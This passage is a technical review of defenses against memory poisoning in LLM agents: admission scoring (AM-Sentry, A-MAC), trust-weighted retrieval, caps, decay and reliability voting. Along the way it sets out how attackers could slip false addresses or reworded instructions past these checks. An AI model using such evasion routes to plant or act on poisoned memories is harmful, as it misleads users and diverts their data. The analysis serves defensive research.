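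The AM-Sentry defense has a storage policy and a screen that checks entries at retrieval. The policy has three versions, S1 to S3, tested mainly against politely worded attacks, which prompt-injection detectors mostly miss.

### S1 and S2: usefulness, source and type

S1 uses a language model to assess whether an entry is likely to be useful and stores it if so. An attacker can easily get an entry stored by making it look useful.

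S2 asks the model to score each entry from 0 to 1 on four fields: origin (o), trust in the information (r), type (t) and usefulness for future tasks (u). Ordinary code then calculates two numbers:

U = 0.6 × u + 0.4 × r

V = t × (1 − o)

U measures how worthwhile the entry is, and V measures how dangerous it is. The rule stores an entry only if U is above 0.4 and V is below 0.6. The scoring guide gives five values for origin and five for type, which produce the following values of V.

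| Type of entry | User (1.0) | Colleague (0.8) | Client (0.5) | Untrusted sender (0.2) | Unknown (0.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction (1.0) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 | **0.80** | **1.00** |
| Workflow (0.7) | 0 | 0.14 | 0.35 | 0.56 | **0.70** |
| Preference (0.5) | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Contact information (0.1) | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Fact (0.0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the bold values are high enough for refusal. These are calculations from the published rule, not test results, and the judge may also give scores between the listed values.

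An email from an untrusted outside sender might report that a colleague's address has changed. It counts as contact information, so V is 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, and the rule allows it because the limit is 0.6. An instruction from the same sender scores 1.0 × 0.8 = 0.80, so the rule blocks it. Yet a false address can lead the agent to send a confidential document to the attacker, just as an instruction can.

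The email still has to pass the usefulness test. If the judge gives it medium marks for both usefulness and trust, U is 0.5 and the rule stores it. With medium usefulness and no trust, U falls to 0.3 and the rule refuses it. But if the judge considers the new address essential, U is 0.6 even with no trust, and the rule stores it. The address of someone the user writes to every day might seem essential, so an attacker can get an untrusted email stored by choosing a subject the judge will rate as highly useful.

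The formula for V has a different weakness. It multiplies the type score by distrust of the source, so a type score of zero makes V zero for every source. Plain facts have a type score of zero, so S2 never refuses one as dangerous, even from an unknown sender. Raising the score for contact information from 0.1 to 0.8 would give the email a V of 0.64 and block it, but would also block every genuine change of address from an untrusted sender.

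### S3: a checklist with a hard limit

S3 uses seven items, all scored so that higher is safer. The last column gives invented scores for the same email.

| Item | Full marks for | Weight in the score | Email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | No potential for harm | None (hard limit) | See below |
| Sensitivity | No sensitive data | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Source trust | The user | 0.3 | 0.0 |
| Contradiction | No conflict with other memories | 0.1 | 0.5 |
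| Instruction | Information, not directions | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Verifiability | A claim that can be checked | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Justification | A clear future use | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The rule first rejects any entry that scores below 0.6 on vulnerability. It then calculates

F = 0.6 × C + 0.4 × N

where C is the average of sensitivity and source trust, and N is the average of the last four items. The weights in the table follow from this formula. Entries with F below 0.4 fail.

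The email's F is 0.3 × 1.0 + 0.1 × (0.5 + 1.0 + 0.0 + 1.0) = 0.55, which is enough to pass even though the email scores zero for source and verifiability. The hard limit on vulnerability is a better safeguard here because high scores elsewhere cannot make up for a low vulnerability score. A good judge should give the email a low score on vulnerability, which covers anything that could redirect the agent's messages. However, the limit might also block a supplier's honest notice of a new address.

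Entries that pass both tests go to a second language model, which checks for signs that the entry manipulated the first. The second model receives the scores and information about the source, but not the entry itself. This seems sensible, because an instruction hidden in the entry cannot reach the second model directly. The second model can still detect a mismatch, for instance if the first gave a message from a stranger the maximum score for source trust.

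S2 has no second judge to catch a wrong origin score, so it would be safer for ordinary code to set that score, as with a trust label.

### How many attacks got into memory

S1 stopped few attacks. It stored nearly all of them with Gemini-2.5-Flash, about 97% with GPT-5.4-mini and about 80% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It stored fewer with Llama 3.1 8B, but also blocked a lot of legitimate information.

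S2 did somewhat better than S1 on two models. The injection success rate fell to between 70% and 84% with Gemini, depending on the agent, and to 71% in the best case with GPT-5.4-mini. With DeepSeek, it was about the same as under S1 and sometimes higher. This is not surprising, since the formula for V can reject so little.

S3 reduced the rate to about 15% on average across those three models. With Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, it stored 77% of the attacks, and Torres and colleagues say the model struggled with the stricter format. These results suggest that a detailed checklist is a poor fit for a model like this, which a builder might choose as a judge to save money.

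For comparison, Torres and colleagues also ran A-MAC, an admission rule meant to keep memory useful. It let in 84% of attacks on average and never fewer than 54%. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Memory Admission Control for LLM Agents*, describe its score as a weighted sum:

S(m) = w₁U + w₂C + w₃N + w₄R + w₅T

U is a language model's estimate of future usefulness, and C measures how closely the entry's wording matches something in the conversation. N is novelty compared with existing memories, R is recency, and T is higher for lasting information, such as preferences, than for passing moods. Zhang and colleagues learned the weights and a threshold of 0.55 from labeled conversations. The rule kept 97% of the entries worth storing, but only 42% of the entries it kept were worth storing.

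Most of these signals would favor a GhostWriter message. The false address is new and recent, and it looks like lasting information. It would also score well on C, which is meant to stop the agent from storing things it has made up, because an entry copied from the attacker's email matches that email perfectly. When a new entry conflicts with an old one, A-MAC merges the two and keeps the version with the higher score, so a false address could replace the true one.

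A-MAC is a tool for keeping memory tidy and was never meant to detect attacks, so none of this is a fault in it. But builders should not expect a rule that selects useful entries to also provide security.

### The retrieval screen

AM-Sentry's second part examines each retrieved entry before the agent uses it. A language model compares the entry with the user's request and drops it for any of four reasons:

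- The entry is not relevant to the request.
- It contains instructions, unless they come from a trusted source.
- It makes a claim from an untrusted outside source that nobody can verify.
- It contradicts trusted information.

With S2 or S3, the screen can also use the scores saved when the agent stored the entry. It also has access to the user's request. An entry about a new address may look harmless when it arrives, but it deserves more suspicion when the agent is about to email a contract.

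With S3 and the screen, the average attack success rate was below 12% on GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek and Gemini, and 20% on Llama. Adding the screen to S1 or S2 also helped a lot, and those two combinations performed about equally well.

The screen's contribution beyond S3 is harder to determine, because the 15% is the share of attacks that entered memory, while the 12% is the share that changed what the agent did. Agents without a defense acted on only about 60% of attacks. At that rate, S3 alone would give an attack success rate of about 9%, which suggests that the screen may add little on the three stronger models. This estimate is rough, because the attacks that get past S3 may be more or less effective than average.

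On Llama, this explanation doesn't fully account for the drop from 77% stored to 20% successful, so the screen probably helped. Torres and colleagues credit the screen with making up for S3's weakness on that model. However, Llama was also the model least likely to act on poisoned entries in the first place.

### The cost in lost information

Torres and colleagues tested the agents' usefulness with questions and tasks based on the simulated week, including some about plans that had changed. For A-Mem, the agent they discuss in most detail, S3 or the screen typically lowered the similarity of its answers to the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Answers under S2 sometimes scored higher than answers without a defense. Llama's scores dropped more as the policies became stricter, and ExpeL also tended to do worse.

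These drawbacks look acceptable, but a week of 32 events is a small test. The paper's five sample events, which include a room change and a postponed demonstration, all come from colleagues, whom S3 scores highly for source trust. Genuine updates from outsiders are more likely to be blocked, so an agent that handles supplier invoices or customer addresses might lose more genuine updates than these results suggest.

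Accuracy scores can also hide lost entries. Bhowmik measured the harm four memory defenses did to ordinary conversations with no attacks. One defense was a retrieval check in which a language model judged each memory and could drop it. The check dropped only 2.2% of the memories it judged, but 14.9% of questions lost at least one because several memories are retrieved for each question. A reviewer who did not know the purpose of the samples found a reason in the text for only 2 of 50 drops.

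The agent's accuracy nevertheless changed by only +0.6 points (95% interval: −2.6 to +3.8). Many of the lost memories were probably irrelevant to the question. The same mistakes could do more damage on another set of questions.

Bhowmik's check had access to neither the user's question nor the source of the memory. AM-Sentry's screen receives the question and can use the source, so it might drop fewer legitimate entries. AM-Sentry's reported results cover answer quality and tool use, but counting the legitimate entries dropped would test this more directly.

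Mistakes seem to be rarer at storage. In the same study, a model that judged each turn of conversation before the agent stored anything blocked 9 of 2,250 turns (0.4%), the same three in each of three runs. The conversations were ordinary chats, with few of the instructions and changed addresses common in office email, so 0.4% is probably close to the lowest rate a builder could expect.

The judge at storage added 1.5% to the agent's token use, and the retrieval check added 3.0%. S3 would use more tokens, since it can call two models for each entry and gives the first a longer checklist.

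### Weights chosen by hand and attackers who know the rule

Torres and colleagues chose AM-Sentry's weights by intuition and say that better weights may exist. Fitting the weights to data, as Zhang and colleagues did for A-MAC, would improve them if the data included both attacks and genuine updates. But no choice of weights in the formula for U could make V sensitive to false facts, because V has no term for whether an entry is true.

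The attackers in these tests also did not know about the defense. Someone who had read the rules could get past S2 by presenting an instruction from an untrusted sender as a description of how a team works, which would lower V from 0.80 to 0.56, below the limit. S3 would be harder to beat, since the attacker would have to convince the first judge that the entry was harmless without making the second suspicious. But both judges are language models, and nobody has measured how often a determined attacker could mislead them. The 15% is therefore the result for messages written without S3 in mind.

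Torres and colleagues tested only emails and calendar invites, but some agents also save reusable skills. According to Dash and colleagues, some of these agents revise a skill each time they use it. If a malicious step runs without an error, the agent treats it as proven and may build later steps around it. An admission rule for skills would have to check every revision as well as the first version.

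## Combining trust with relevance at retrieval

Some poisoned entries will get past any admission rule, so an agent also needs to use trust when it retrieves. The retriever has a similarity score for every entry, and the store may also hold a trust label or trust score. The table lists five ways to combine similarity with trust. Here sim is an entry's similarity to the question, τ is its trust value from 0 to 1, and k is the number of entries that reach the prompt.

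| Rule | How it works | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Hard filter | Drop every entry with τ below a minimum, then rank the rest by sim | The agent loses true entries from low-trust sources |
| Weighted sum | Rank by w_s × sim + w_t × τ | A small trust weight changes nothing, and a large one works like a hard filter |
| Product | Rank by sim × τ | A trust value at or near zero removes an entry, however relevant it is |
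| Cap | Rank by sim, but give untrusted entries at most c of the k places | Poison can take all c places |
| Source note | Rank by sim and tell the model where each entry came from | The model may ignore the note |

### Removing untrusted entries before ranking

With a hard filter, an attacker gains nothing by matching the question more closely, because the filter removes low-trust entries before the system ranks the rest by similarity. The memory in *SAFE-Mem* (2026) works this way, so only entries that its rules admit become candidates for retrieval. On MPBench, a benchmark of memory poisoning by Dash and colleagues, attacks on a GPT-4o-mini agent with this memory succeeded between 6.2% and 7.1% of the time, regardless of how many entries the agent retrieved. Without a defense, 49.8% of attacks succeeded.

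Retrieving more entries usually helps the attacker. When Sunil and colleagues attacked an undefended GPT-4o-mini agent whose memory already held some legitimate entries, the attack succeeded 6% of the time with 3 retrieved entries, 20% with 5 and 38% with 10.

The filter also removes true entries. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tested an assistant for building regulations that excluded any document whose fingerprint was missing from an approved list. Such a filter cannot distinguish a poisoned new document from a genuine new amendment, and users of regulations need new amendments most.

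The same test also showed that the filter was incomplete. LightRAG, the retrieval system tested, stores documents both as passages and as a graph of entities and relationships, each with a short description. The filter covered only the passages, and every attack that still succeeded came through the descriptions. In a separate trial, excluding an unregistered amendment seemed to have no downside, but only because its wording still reached the prompt through the graph in 14 of 16 measurable cases.

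Some retrieval filters judge an entry's text and ignore its source. *SMSR* (2026) argues that no fixed filter of this kind can guarantee protection in the worst case, because for any question an attacker can write fluent text that is similar enough to pass. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen partly avoids this problem because it can use the source as well as the text. *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) describes a gate that can pass, block or escalate each retrieved document, so a builder can escalate a relevant entry from a doubtful source instead of having to keep or drop it.

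### The margin in a weighted sum

A weighted sum is meant to be less strict than a filter, since an untrusted entry loses points but stays in the ranking. Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi helped build, adds terms for similarity, trust, past usefulness, age and source metadata. The calculation below assumes that two competing entries score the same on the last three.

On the Aegis label scale, an internal entry has a trust value of 0.7 and an untrusted one has 0.0. Let s_u be the similarity of the untrusted entry and s_t that of the internal one. The untrusted entry ranks higher when

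w_s × s_u + w_t × 0.0 > w_s × s_t + w_t × 0.7

which rearranges to

s_u − s_t > (w_t × 0.7) / w_s

The right-hand side is the margin, the lead in similarity that an untrusted entry needs. Aegis originally shipped with a similarity weight of 0.60 and a trust weight of 0.15, so the margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Karunanidhi then tried weights of 0.45 and 0.35, which give 0.35 × 0.7 / 0.45 = 0.544. (One sentence in the paper states the inequality the wrong way round, but the numbers are right.)

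Two invented cases illustrate the effect of these margins. In the first, a user asks how many playlists they have. The store holds the user's own earlier remark, with a similarity of 0.50, and a false entry written to echo the question, with a similarity of 0.82. In the second, the user asks when their flight leaves. The airline's email contains the answer and has a similarity of 0.90, but it came from outside and counts as untrusted. The competing entry is an old internal chat about luggage, with a similarity of 0.40.

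| Entry | Similarity | Trust value | Score, shipped weights | Score, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's remark about playlists (true) | 0.50 | 0.7 | 0.405 | **0.470** |
| Poison about playlists (false) | 0.82 | 0.0 | **0.492** | 0.369 |
| Airline's email (true) | 0.90 | 0.0 | **0.540** | 0.405 |
| Chat about luggage (irrelevant) | 0.40 | 0.7 | 0.345 | **0.425** |

Bold marks the winner of each pair. The shipped weights produce the right result for the flight and the wrong one for the playlists, and the raised weights do the reverse.

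### The test on LongMemEval

Karunanidhi tested both settings on the 120 LongMemEval questions for which the Aegis filter had admitted all 360 false entries. Each question had its own store, with about 250 rounds of genuine conversation labeled internal and three of the false entries labeled untrusted. The agent retrieved 15 entries per question. Claude Sonnet 5 then answered from those entries alone, or declined if they did not contain the answer.

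| Set-up | Accuracy | Utility retained | Poison as a share of retrieved entries | Questions with poison ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no trust weighting | 0.300 | 35% | 20.0% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 37% | 20.0% | 87% |
| Attack, raised weights | 0.475 | 56% | 8.8% | 2% |

Karunanidhi reports that the default weights in their own product gained two correct answers out of 120, which could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The gain was small because the false entries reused the wording of the questions, so they beat the genuine evidence by 0.32 in similarity, well over the 0.175 they needed to outrank it. The trust term pushed false entries out of first place for 13% of questions, but all three still reached the prompt every time.

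The raised weights improved accuracy (p = 0.0015), but it was still far below 0.850, even though a false entry almost never ranked first. On average, about 1.3 false entries out of 15 got into the prompt. A false entry can apparently reduce accuracy a lot even when it ranks low, so keeping it out of the prompt seems to matter more than ranking it below true entries.

### When untrusted entries are harmless, or hold the answer

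In that test, every untrusted entry was poisoned and every internal entry was genuine, so the label perfectly identified malicious entries, which it would never do in real use. Karunanidhi built two more collections, Corpus M and Corpus N, to correct this.

| | Untrusted content | Accuracy, no trust weighting | Accuracy, raised weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus M | The poison, plus genuine conversation that no question needed (18.7% of the store) | 0.317 | 0.700 |
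| Corpus N | The conversation that held the answers, with no poison anywhere | 0.858 | 0.042 |

Corpus M shows that the defense can work when about 94% of untrusted entries are harmless. But those entries were useless for the questions asked, so removing them did not hurt performance and may have improved it by reducing distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit.

It is also unclear why the same weights reached 0.700 here and only 0.475 in the first test. The effect of distraction seems too small to explain the gap, because the agent scored 0.850 on the clean store with all of that conversation present. Less poison may have reached the prompt, but the paper does not report how much did for Corpus M.

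The result on Corpus N is more important. With the raised weights, the agent answered 5 of 120 questions correctly, compared with 103 without trust weighting. No entry containing an answer reached the prompt for any question. Karunanidhi had recorded this prediction before running the test, and the arithmetic makes the result nearly inevitable. At the raised weights, an internal entry gets 0.245 points from its label alone. An untrusted entry needs a similarity of 0.544 to match that, so below that level it ranks below even an internal entry with a similarity of zero. With about 250 entries competing for 15 places, it cannot reach the prompt.

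Karunanidhi describes this as a hard filter in disguise. That is fair for ordinary untrusted text, but poisoned text can still get through. A poisoned entry with a similarity of 0.82 ranks below only those internal entries with a similarity above 0.276, so it is retrieved whenever there are fewer than 15 of them. This is probably how some poison got through in the first test. The raised weights therefore exclude legitimate evidence more thoroughly than they exclude text written to match the question.

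The damage was at least visible in 96.2% of cases, because the agent said it could not answer instead of making something up. But attackers can exploit this by getting genuine content labeled untrusted, so that the agent stops using it.

Few real stores would be as extreme as Corpus N. Karunanidhi expects losses to grow in proportion to the share of untrusted evidence, so an agent with 10% untrusted evidence would lose about 10% of the questions it could have answered. That looks optimistic for questions that depend on several entries. If an answer needs three entries and each has a 10% chance of being untrusted, 27% of such questions would lose at least one entry.

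### Whether some other weight would work

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight is usable in this type of score, because any weight large enough to stop a capable attacker also excludes all untrusted content. But the experiment tested only two weights and none in between.

A middle setting can put the true entry first in both invented cases. The margin has to be above 0.32 to get the playlists right and below 0.50 to get the flight right. Weights of 0.51 for similarity and 0.29 for trust, for example, give a margin of about 0.40.

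A different argument supports a version of Karunanidhi's conclusion. If a poisoned entry and an honest entry both come from untrusted sources, and the poison is more similar to the question, any rule that uses only label and similarity will rank the poison higher, because the labels are the same. Such a rule cannot admit the honest entry and keep the poison out, whether it is a filter, sum, product or cap, and whatever its weights. The problem doesn't arise for the airline's email, which is more similar to the question than the poison is, but the genuine evidence in LongMemEval was 0.32 less similar than the poison.

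A middle weight could still be a reasonable compromise, though nobody knows how well it would work. It would favor trusted evidence but leave room for untrusted evidence when there is nothing else. It would also let in more poisoned content than the raised weights did, and accuracy was only 0.475 even with those.

The result also depends on the encoder, and Karunanidhi used only one. An encoder that spreads its similarity scores more widely would give untrusted entries a better chance of being retrieved. A builder can check this without running a language model by measuring, for a sample of questions, how far the right entry's similarity exceeds that of the fifteenth-best trusted entry. If that lead is usually smaller than the margin, the agent will usually miss the right entry when it comes from an untrusted source.

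Adding a third signal to the sum does not obviously help. *TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026) weights provenance at 0.45, consistency with the other retrieved documents at 0.35 and relevance at only 0.20, and drops any document that scores below 0.35. A document with no credit for provenance can still score 0.55 if it is relevant and agrees with the others, as five matching false documents will. Once reformatted poisoned text had passed the system's entry filter, attacks on one collection succeeded 62% of the time with the remaining defenses and 56% of the time with no defenses.

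### Multiplying trust by similarity

Multiplying trust by similarity gives an entry with near-zero similarity a near-zero score, whatever its trust label. If the two are added instead, the luggage chat's label raises its score even when the chat has nothing to do with the question.

Multiplying relevance by the Aegis label values would not work, because the value for untrusted is 0.0 and every untrusted entry would score zero. The rule would then exclude untrusted entries whenever enough trusted ones were available. A builder would have to give untrusted entries some value x above zero. In the playlist case, the true entry wins if 0.82x is less than 0.50 × 0.7, so x must be below 0.427. In the flight case, the email wins if 0.90x is more than 0.40 × 0.7, so x must be above 0.311. A value of 0.37 satisfies both conditions.

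That range comes from the invented numbers, and another store might not have one. Untrusted evidence with a similarity of 0.50 would score 0.185 and rank below any internal entry with a similarity above 0.264, which could include much of a store about a single person's life. The case for a product rule rests on arithmetic, since nobody appears to have tested one against memory poisoning.

### Limiting how many untrusted entries get in

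Karunanidhi proposes limiting how much of the prompt untrusted entries can occupy instead of adjusting their scores. An attacker cannot exceed the limit by writing text that matches the query more closely, and untrusted evidence can still get in when it is the best available. But Karunanidhi neither built nor tested this limit, and nobody else seems to have published a test since.

The first experiment suggests that the cap would need to be tight. Without a defense, all three false entries filled places, taking up 20% of the 15, so a cap of 20% would have removed nothing. A cap of one entry would have left slightly less poison than the raised weights did on average, and accuracy with the raised weights was only 0.475.

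Mohanty and colleagues give a rough guide to what share of poisoned documents an agent can tolerate. With their defense running, attacks succeeded 13% of the time when one in five retrieved documents was poisoned and 42% when two in five were. They had expected the defense to hold until half of the documents were poisoned, but the limits they measured in three collections were 21%, 25% and 56%. If an agent retrieves only five entries, one untrusted entry already makes up a fifth of them.

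In Corpus N, where untrusted entries made up about half of what the undefended agent retrieved, a tight cap would also make the agent do worse on questions that draw on many sessions. Three places might be enough for questions with a single piece of evidence, since that evidence should rank near the top. Retrieving more entries to make room is not a good solution either. On LongMemEval's multi-session questions, with no attack, accuracy fell from 0.742 with 15 entries to 0.677 with 30 and 0.613 with 50, because the model began to count irrelevant material.

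The bigger problem is that a quota can exclude genuine evidence when the evidence and the poison are both untrusted. The places go to the most similar untrusted entries, and in the experiment those were the false ones, so three false entries would take all three places. Karunanidhi says that a quota cannot drive genuine evidence to zero because it reserves space for it, but that space can go to the poison instead. Reserving a minimum number of places for untrusted content would make this worse by guaranteeing the attacker a place. A separate limit for each source would stop one web page from taking every place, though an attacker can publish on several sites.

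Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a different kind of cap, which limits how much each report counts. The memory in that work, Nous, keeps a probability for each possible value of a fact and updates it with every new report. The weight of a report is

r = min(provenance, content)

where provenance is the trust value of the channel and content is a model's estimate of how confident the wording sounds. Confident wording can lower a report's weight but never raise it above the channel's value. The limit is necessary because wording is easy to fake: Singh's model gave authoritative false statements an average of 0.96.

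In Singh's simulation, attacks never succeeded against four trusted reports, even with as many as 50 false reports from a channel rated 0.2. The three simpler memories that Singh compared all ended with a 100% attack success rate. The number of false reports made no difference because, when a fact has two possible values, each report multiplies the odds of the value it supports by r / (1 − r), where r is the channel's rating. At r = 0.2 this factor is one quarter, so every false report makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 a report has no effect, and above that each false report makes the false value more likely, which fits Singh's finding that the defense fails above about 0.55.

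The drawback is that the same formula treats any report from a channel rated below 0.5 as evidence against its claim, even when the claim is true. When Singh sent true corrections through a channel rated 0.3, accuracy fell from 100% to 54%. Attack success also returned to 100% when the false reports passed through a trusted tool and took on its rating. These were synthetic tests with correct ratings supplied in advance, so they illustrate the mechanism but provide little evidence about performance in use.

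### Telling the model where an entry came from

A source note is a line about an entry's origin that the retriever passes to the model along with the entry. The model uses the note to decide how much to rely on the entry, and the ranking stays the same. *TAME* (2026) similarly stores a trust annotation with each memory to warn the agent of risks in reusing it.

This approach avoids the problem with rules based only on label and similarity, because the model also reads the text. Given suitable notes, a capable model could rely on the user rather than a web page for facts about the user's playlists, and on the airline's email for facts about the flight. The approach still depends on the model's judgment, and the evidence on that is mixed.

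- *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* cites Liang and colleagues (2026), who found that a simple credibility annotation was the most effective of the defenses they tested. The best of several defenses may still let many attacks through.
- In *ConflictScore* (2026), a model assessed how trustworthy its retrieved documents were before rewriting its answers. Its score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, rose only from 85.03 to 85.19. The model had to judge the documents for itself, so the result may not carry over to notes that the platform supplies.

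As with any record of origin, the platform should write the note and keep it separate from the entry's text.

A builder can measure whether a note has any effect. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) uses an index for questions with numerical answers:

reliance = (model's answer − average of the other sources) / (doubtful source's figure − average of the other sources)

If the other sources average 100, the doubtful source gives 140, and the model answers 130, reliance is 30/40, or 0.75. If reliance is still 0.75 after the builder adds a note, the note has not changed the model's reliance on that source.

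### Trust that fades with age

The retrieval stage that Sunil and colleagues designed combines a filter with a ranking rule and makes trust decline over time. It reduces each entry's stored trust score according to its age, drops entries below a threshold, and ranks the rest by a combination of similarity and trust. The reasoning is that old information is more likely to be out of date or corrupted. Sunil and colleagues do not give a formula or a rate of decline. A common choice is a half-life h, the time in which the score halves:

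effective trust = stored trust × 0.5^(age / h)

With an illustrative half-life of 90 days and a threshold of 0.5, an entry with a score of 1.0 drops out after 90 days. A true note of a patient's penicillin allergy, made two years ago, would have an effective trust score below 0.01. A false entry planted last week with an initial score of 0.6 would still score 0.57 and pass. A longer half-life keeps the allergy note for longer, but it also keeps poisoned entries for longer. An attacker can also plant the false entry again.

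How quickly information goes out of date depends on the subject. In *Chronofy* (2026), the best decay rate ranged from 0 for stable diagnoses to 10 for political events, and ranking by recency alone made results worse. The agent that Sunil and colleagues defended works with hospital records, where many facts should not lose any weight as they age.

Decay helps when the danger is outdated text and the dates are reliable. In *Stale-Document Poisoning* (2026), a recency rule reduced the number of GPT-4o answers corrupted by old documents from 16 of 66 to none. The paper calls this test idealized because the current document always had a correct date. Decay doesn't protect against an attacker's new entry, because its date is also correct and recent.

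Rankings that reward freshness give that entry a direct advantage. *Freshness and the Limits of Heuristic Trend Detection in Temporal RAG* (2025) uses

score = 0.7 × sim + 0.3 × 0.5^(age in days / 14)

By the same reasoning as for the trust margin, a new entry ranks above a very old one unless the old one's similarity score is higher by 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. *When Old Facts Return* (2026) also warns that sorting by recency can sacrifice relevance.

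Implementation details can also cancel the protection. *MemX* (2026) measures an entry's age from when the agent last retrieved it, if it ever has. A poisoned entry that matches a common question would therefore count as recent indefinitely, while a true entry that is rarely needed would lose weight. *MEMTIER* (2026) lifts the age penalty from entries whose wording closely matches the query. This helps the agent retrieve old facts, but a poisoned entry that copies the question's wording would also escape the penalty.

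Sunil and colleagues predicted that decay would make memory heal itself, with attacks succeeding less often as poisoned entries aged. Neither of their runs tested this. In the GPT-4o-mini run, the agent stored no entries that could age. In the Gemini run, the poisoned and benign entries all had perfect scores, so decay would remove those of the same age together. To show that memory heals, a test would have to find that poisoned entries disappear faster than useful ones.

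Time alone gives little protection against planted entries. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) reports a test in which attack success was 45% or 65%, depending on the set-up, when the question came soon after the planted entry, and 75% in both set-ups at the longest gap. The paper suggests that later conversation on other topics left fewer recent clean entries to compete with the planted one, and it recommends filtering entries when they are written rather than relying on decay.

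Freshness may be more useful as a warning. *Coverage Is Not Containment* (2026) studies attackers who add a tight group of similar documents aimed at one question. Its detector looks for recent groups that dominate the results for one question but are rarely retrieved for others. Genuine new material tends to be retrieved for many questions. At a false positive rate of 1%, the detector caught every attack, while the best detector working only at entry caught 4.2%. An attacker might evade it by sending enough varied questions to make the documents look popular.

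A system can also lower its trust in a source because of the source's behavior, regardless of how old its entries are. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives each agent that writes to a shared memory a starting trust score of 0.667 and adjusts it based on the agent's actions. In a simulation, one agent behaved well for 100 operations and then began adding contradictory content, which lowered its score from 0.902 to 0.249. This method targets the attacker more precisely than a half-life does, but it works only if the system notices the bad entries. A false playlist count that contradicts nothing in memory would not lower the score.

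## Checking retrieved entries against one another

Ranking entries by similarity and source is a poor way to choose between two untrusted entries that contradict each other. Some defenses therefore compare the retrieved entries and give more trust to those that agree. Agreement is good evidence if the entries have different authors, but almost none if one attacker wrote them all.

### Reliability-weighted voting

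Suppose several sources answer the same yes-or-no question, and each is right with a known probability p. If their mistakes are independent, the most accurate way to combine their answers is a weighted vote in which each source counts for

weight = log(p / (1 − p))

where log is the natural logarithm. The formula follows from Bayes' rule if both answers start out equally likely. As in Singh's Nous memory, each report multiplies the odds of its answer by p / (1 − p), and logarithms turn the product into a sum.

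A source that is right 90% of the time has a weight of 2.20, and one that is right 60% of the time has a weight of 0.41. Five of the weaker sources add up to 2.03, so the strong source outvotes them. Six add up to 2.43 and win. If all seven sources are independent, the six should win, because their answer has a 56% chance of being right. But if five of the six copied the sixth, they add no evidence, and the vote still picks their answer even though it has only a 14% chance of being right.

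An attacker can exploit this by repeating one claim through several mediocre sources, a false corroboration that Louck counts as a form of laundering. The attacker needs fewer copies when a question has many possible answers, as with an account number, than when the answer is yes or no. With many possible answers, independent sources would rarely make the same mistake, so their agreement is stronger evidence. If there are nine possible answers and mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the correct weight becomes log(8p / (1 − p)). Two weak sources that agree then total 4.97, which beats the strong source's 4.28.

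### Estimating how reliable a source is

In practice, nobody knows p. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, estimate it by checking the sources against each other. Their system, RA-RAG, does this before it answers any user's question:

1. Write factual questions based on the sources' documents, and have a language model answer each one from each source separately. If a source has nothing relevant, the model answers "I don't know".
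2. Give every source a weight of 1 and hold a vote on each question, after grouping answers that mean the same thing.
3. Set each source's estimated reliability w to the share of its answers that matched the winner.
4. Change each source's weight to N × w − 1, where N is the number of sources, and repeat from the vote until the weights settle.

These weights are a simpler substitute for the logarithmic ones. With nine sources, a reliability of 0.9 gives a weight of 7.1 and a reliability of 0.1 gives −0.1. For each question, RA-RAG checks sources from most to least reliable until it finds four with relevant content, then takes a weighted vote among them. With 1,000 sources, this reduced model calls per question from 1,000 to about 9, and accuracy fell only from 78.0% to 76.8%.

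In the harshest test, honest sources were right 90% of the time and adversaries 10% of the time. The table gives accuracy with Llama 3 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries.

| Adversaries among nine sources | One | Three | Five | Seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 61.2% | 50.3% | 40.9% | 29.4% |
| Unweighted vote | 74.0% | 68.6% | 55.7% | 32.7% |
| RA-RAG | 73.7% | 71.7% | 67.2% | 55.8% |
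| Weighted vote with the true reliabilities | 74.5% | 71.9% | 67.0% | 55.8% |

RA-RAG did about as well as a vote weighted by the sources' true reliabilities, even when seven of the nine sources were adversaries. This is surprising, since RA-RAG starts by giving every source an equal vote. The method worked here because each adversary picked its wrong answer at random from a list of nine, so the adversaries mostly contradicted each other while the honest sources agreed.

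If one attacker controlled seven websites and put the same false answer on all of them, the attacker would usually win the first vote. The seven sites would then earn high reliability scores, and later rounds would reinforce the mistake. Hwang and colleagues did not test collusion. An attacker could also earn a good score by publishing accurate information on everything except one target question. Hwang and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which someone hacks a reliable account and the account keeps its score until the next update.

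RA-RAG's estimates for real sources were fairly close to the reference figures. Using news reports for comparison, it rated two politicians at 0.175 and 0.539, while fact-checkers' verdicts gave 0.165 and 0.606. It rated a breaking-news account on X at 0.660, against a true figure of 0.738. Hwang and colleagues attribute the lower accuracy on that account's individual claims to a shortage of other reports to check them against. The same shortage would affect personal facts in an agent's memory.

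### Keeping the largest set that agrees

ReliabilityRAG does not need to estimate anyone's reliability. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, designed it for web search and use the search engine's ranking as a sign of reliability, on the grounds that attackers find it harder to reach the top results. It works as follows:

1. Have the language model answer the question from each retrieved document alone, and drop any document that yields "I don't know".
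2. Compare every pair of answers with a natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement contradicts another.
3. Find the largest set of documents whose answers do not contradict each other. If several sets are equally large, take the one with the higher-ranked documents.
4. Answer the question from that set.

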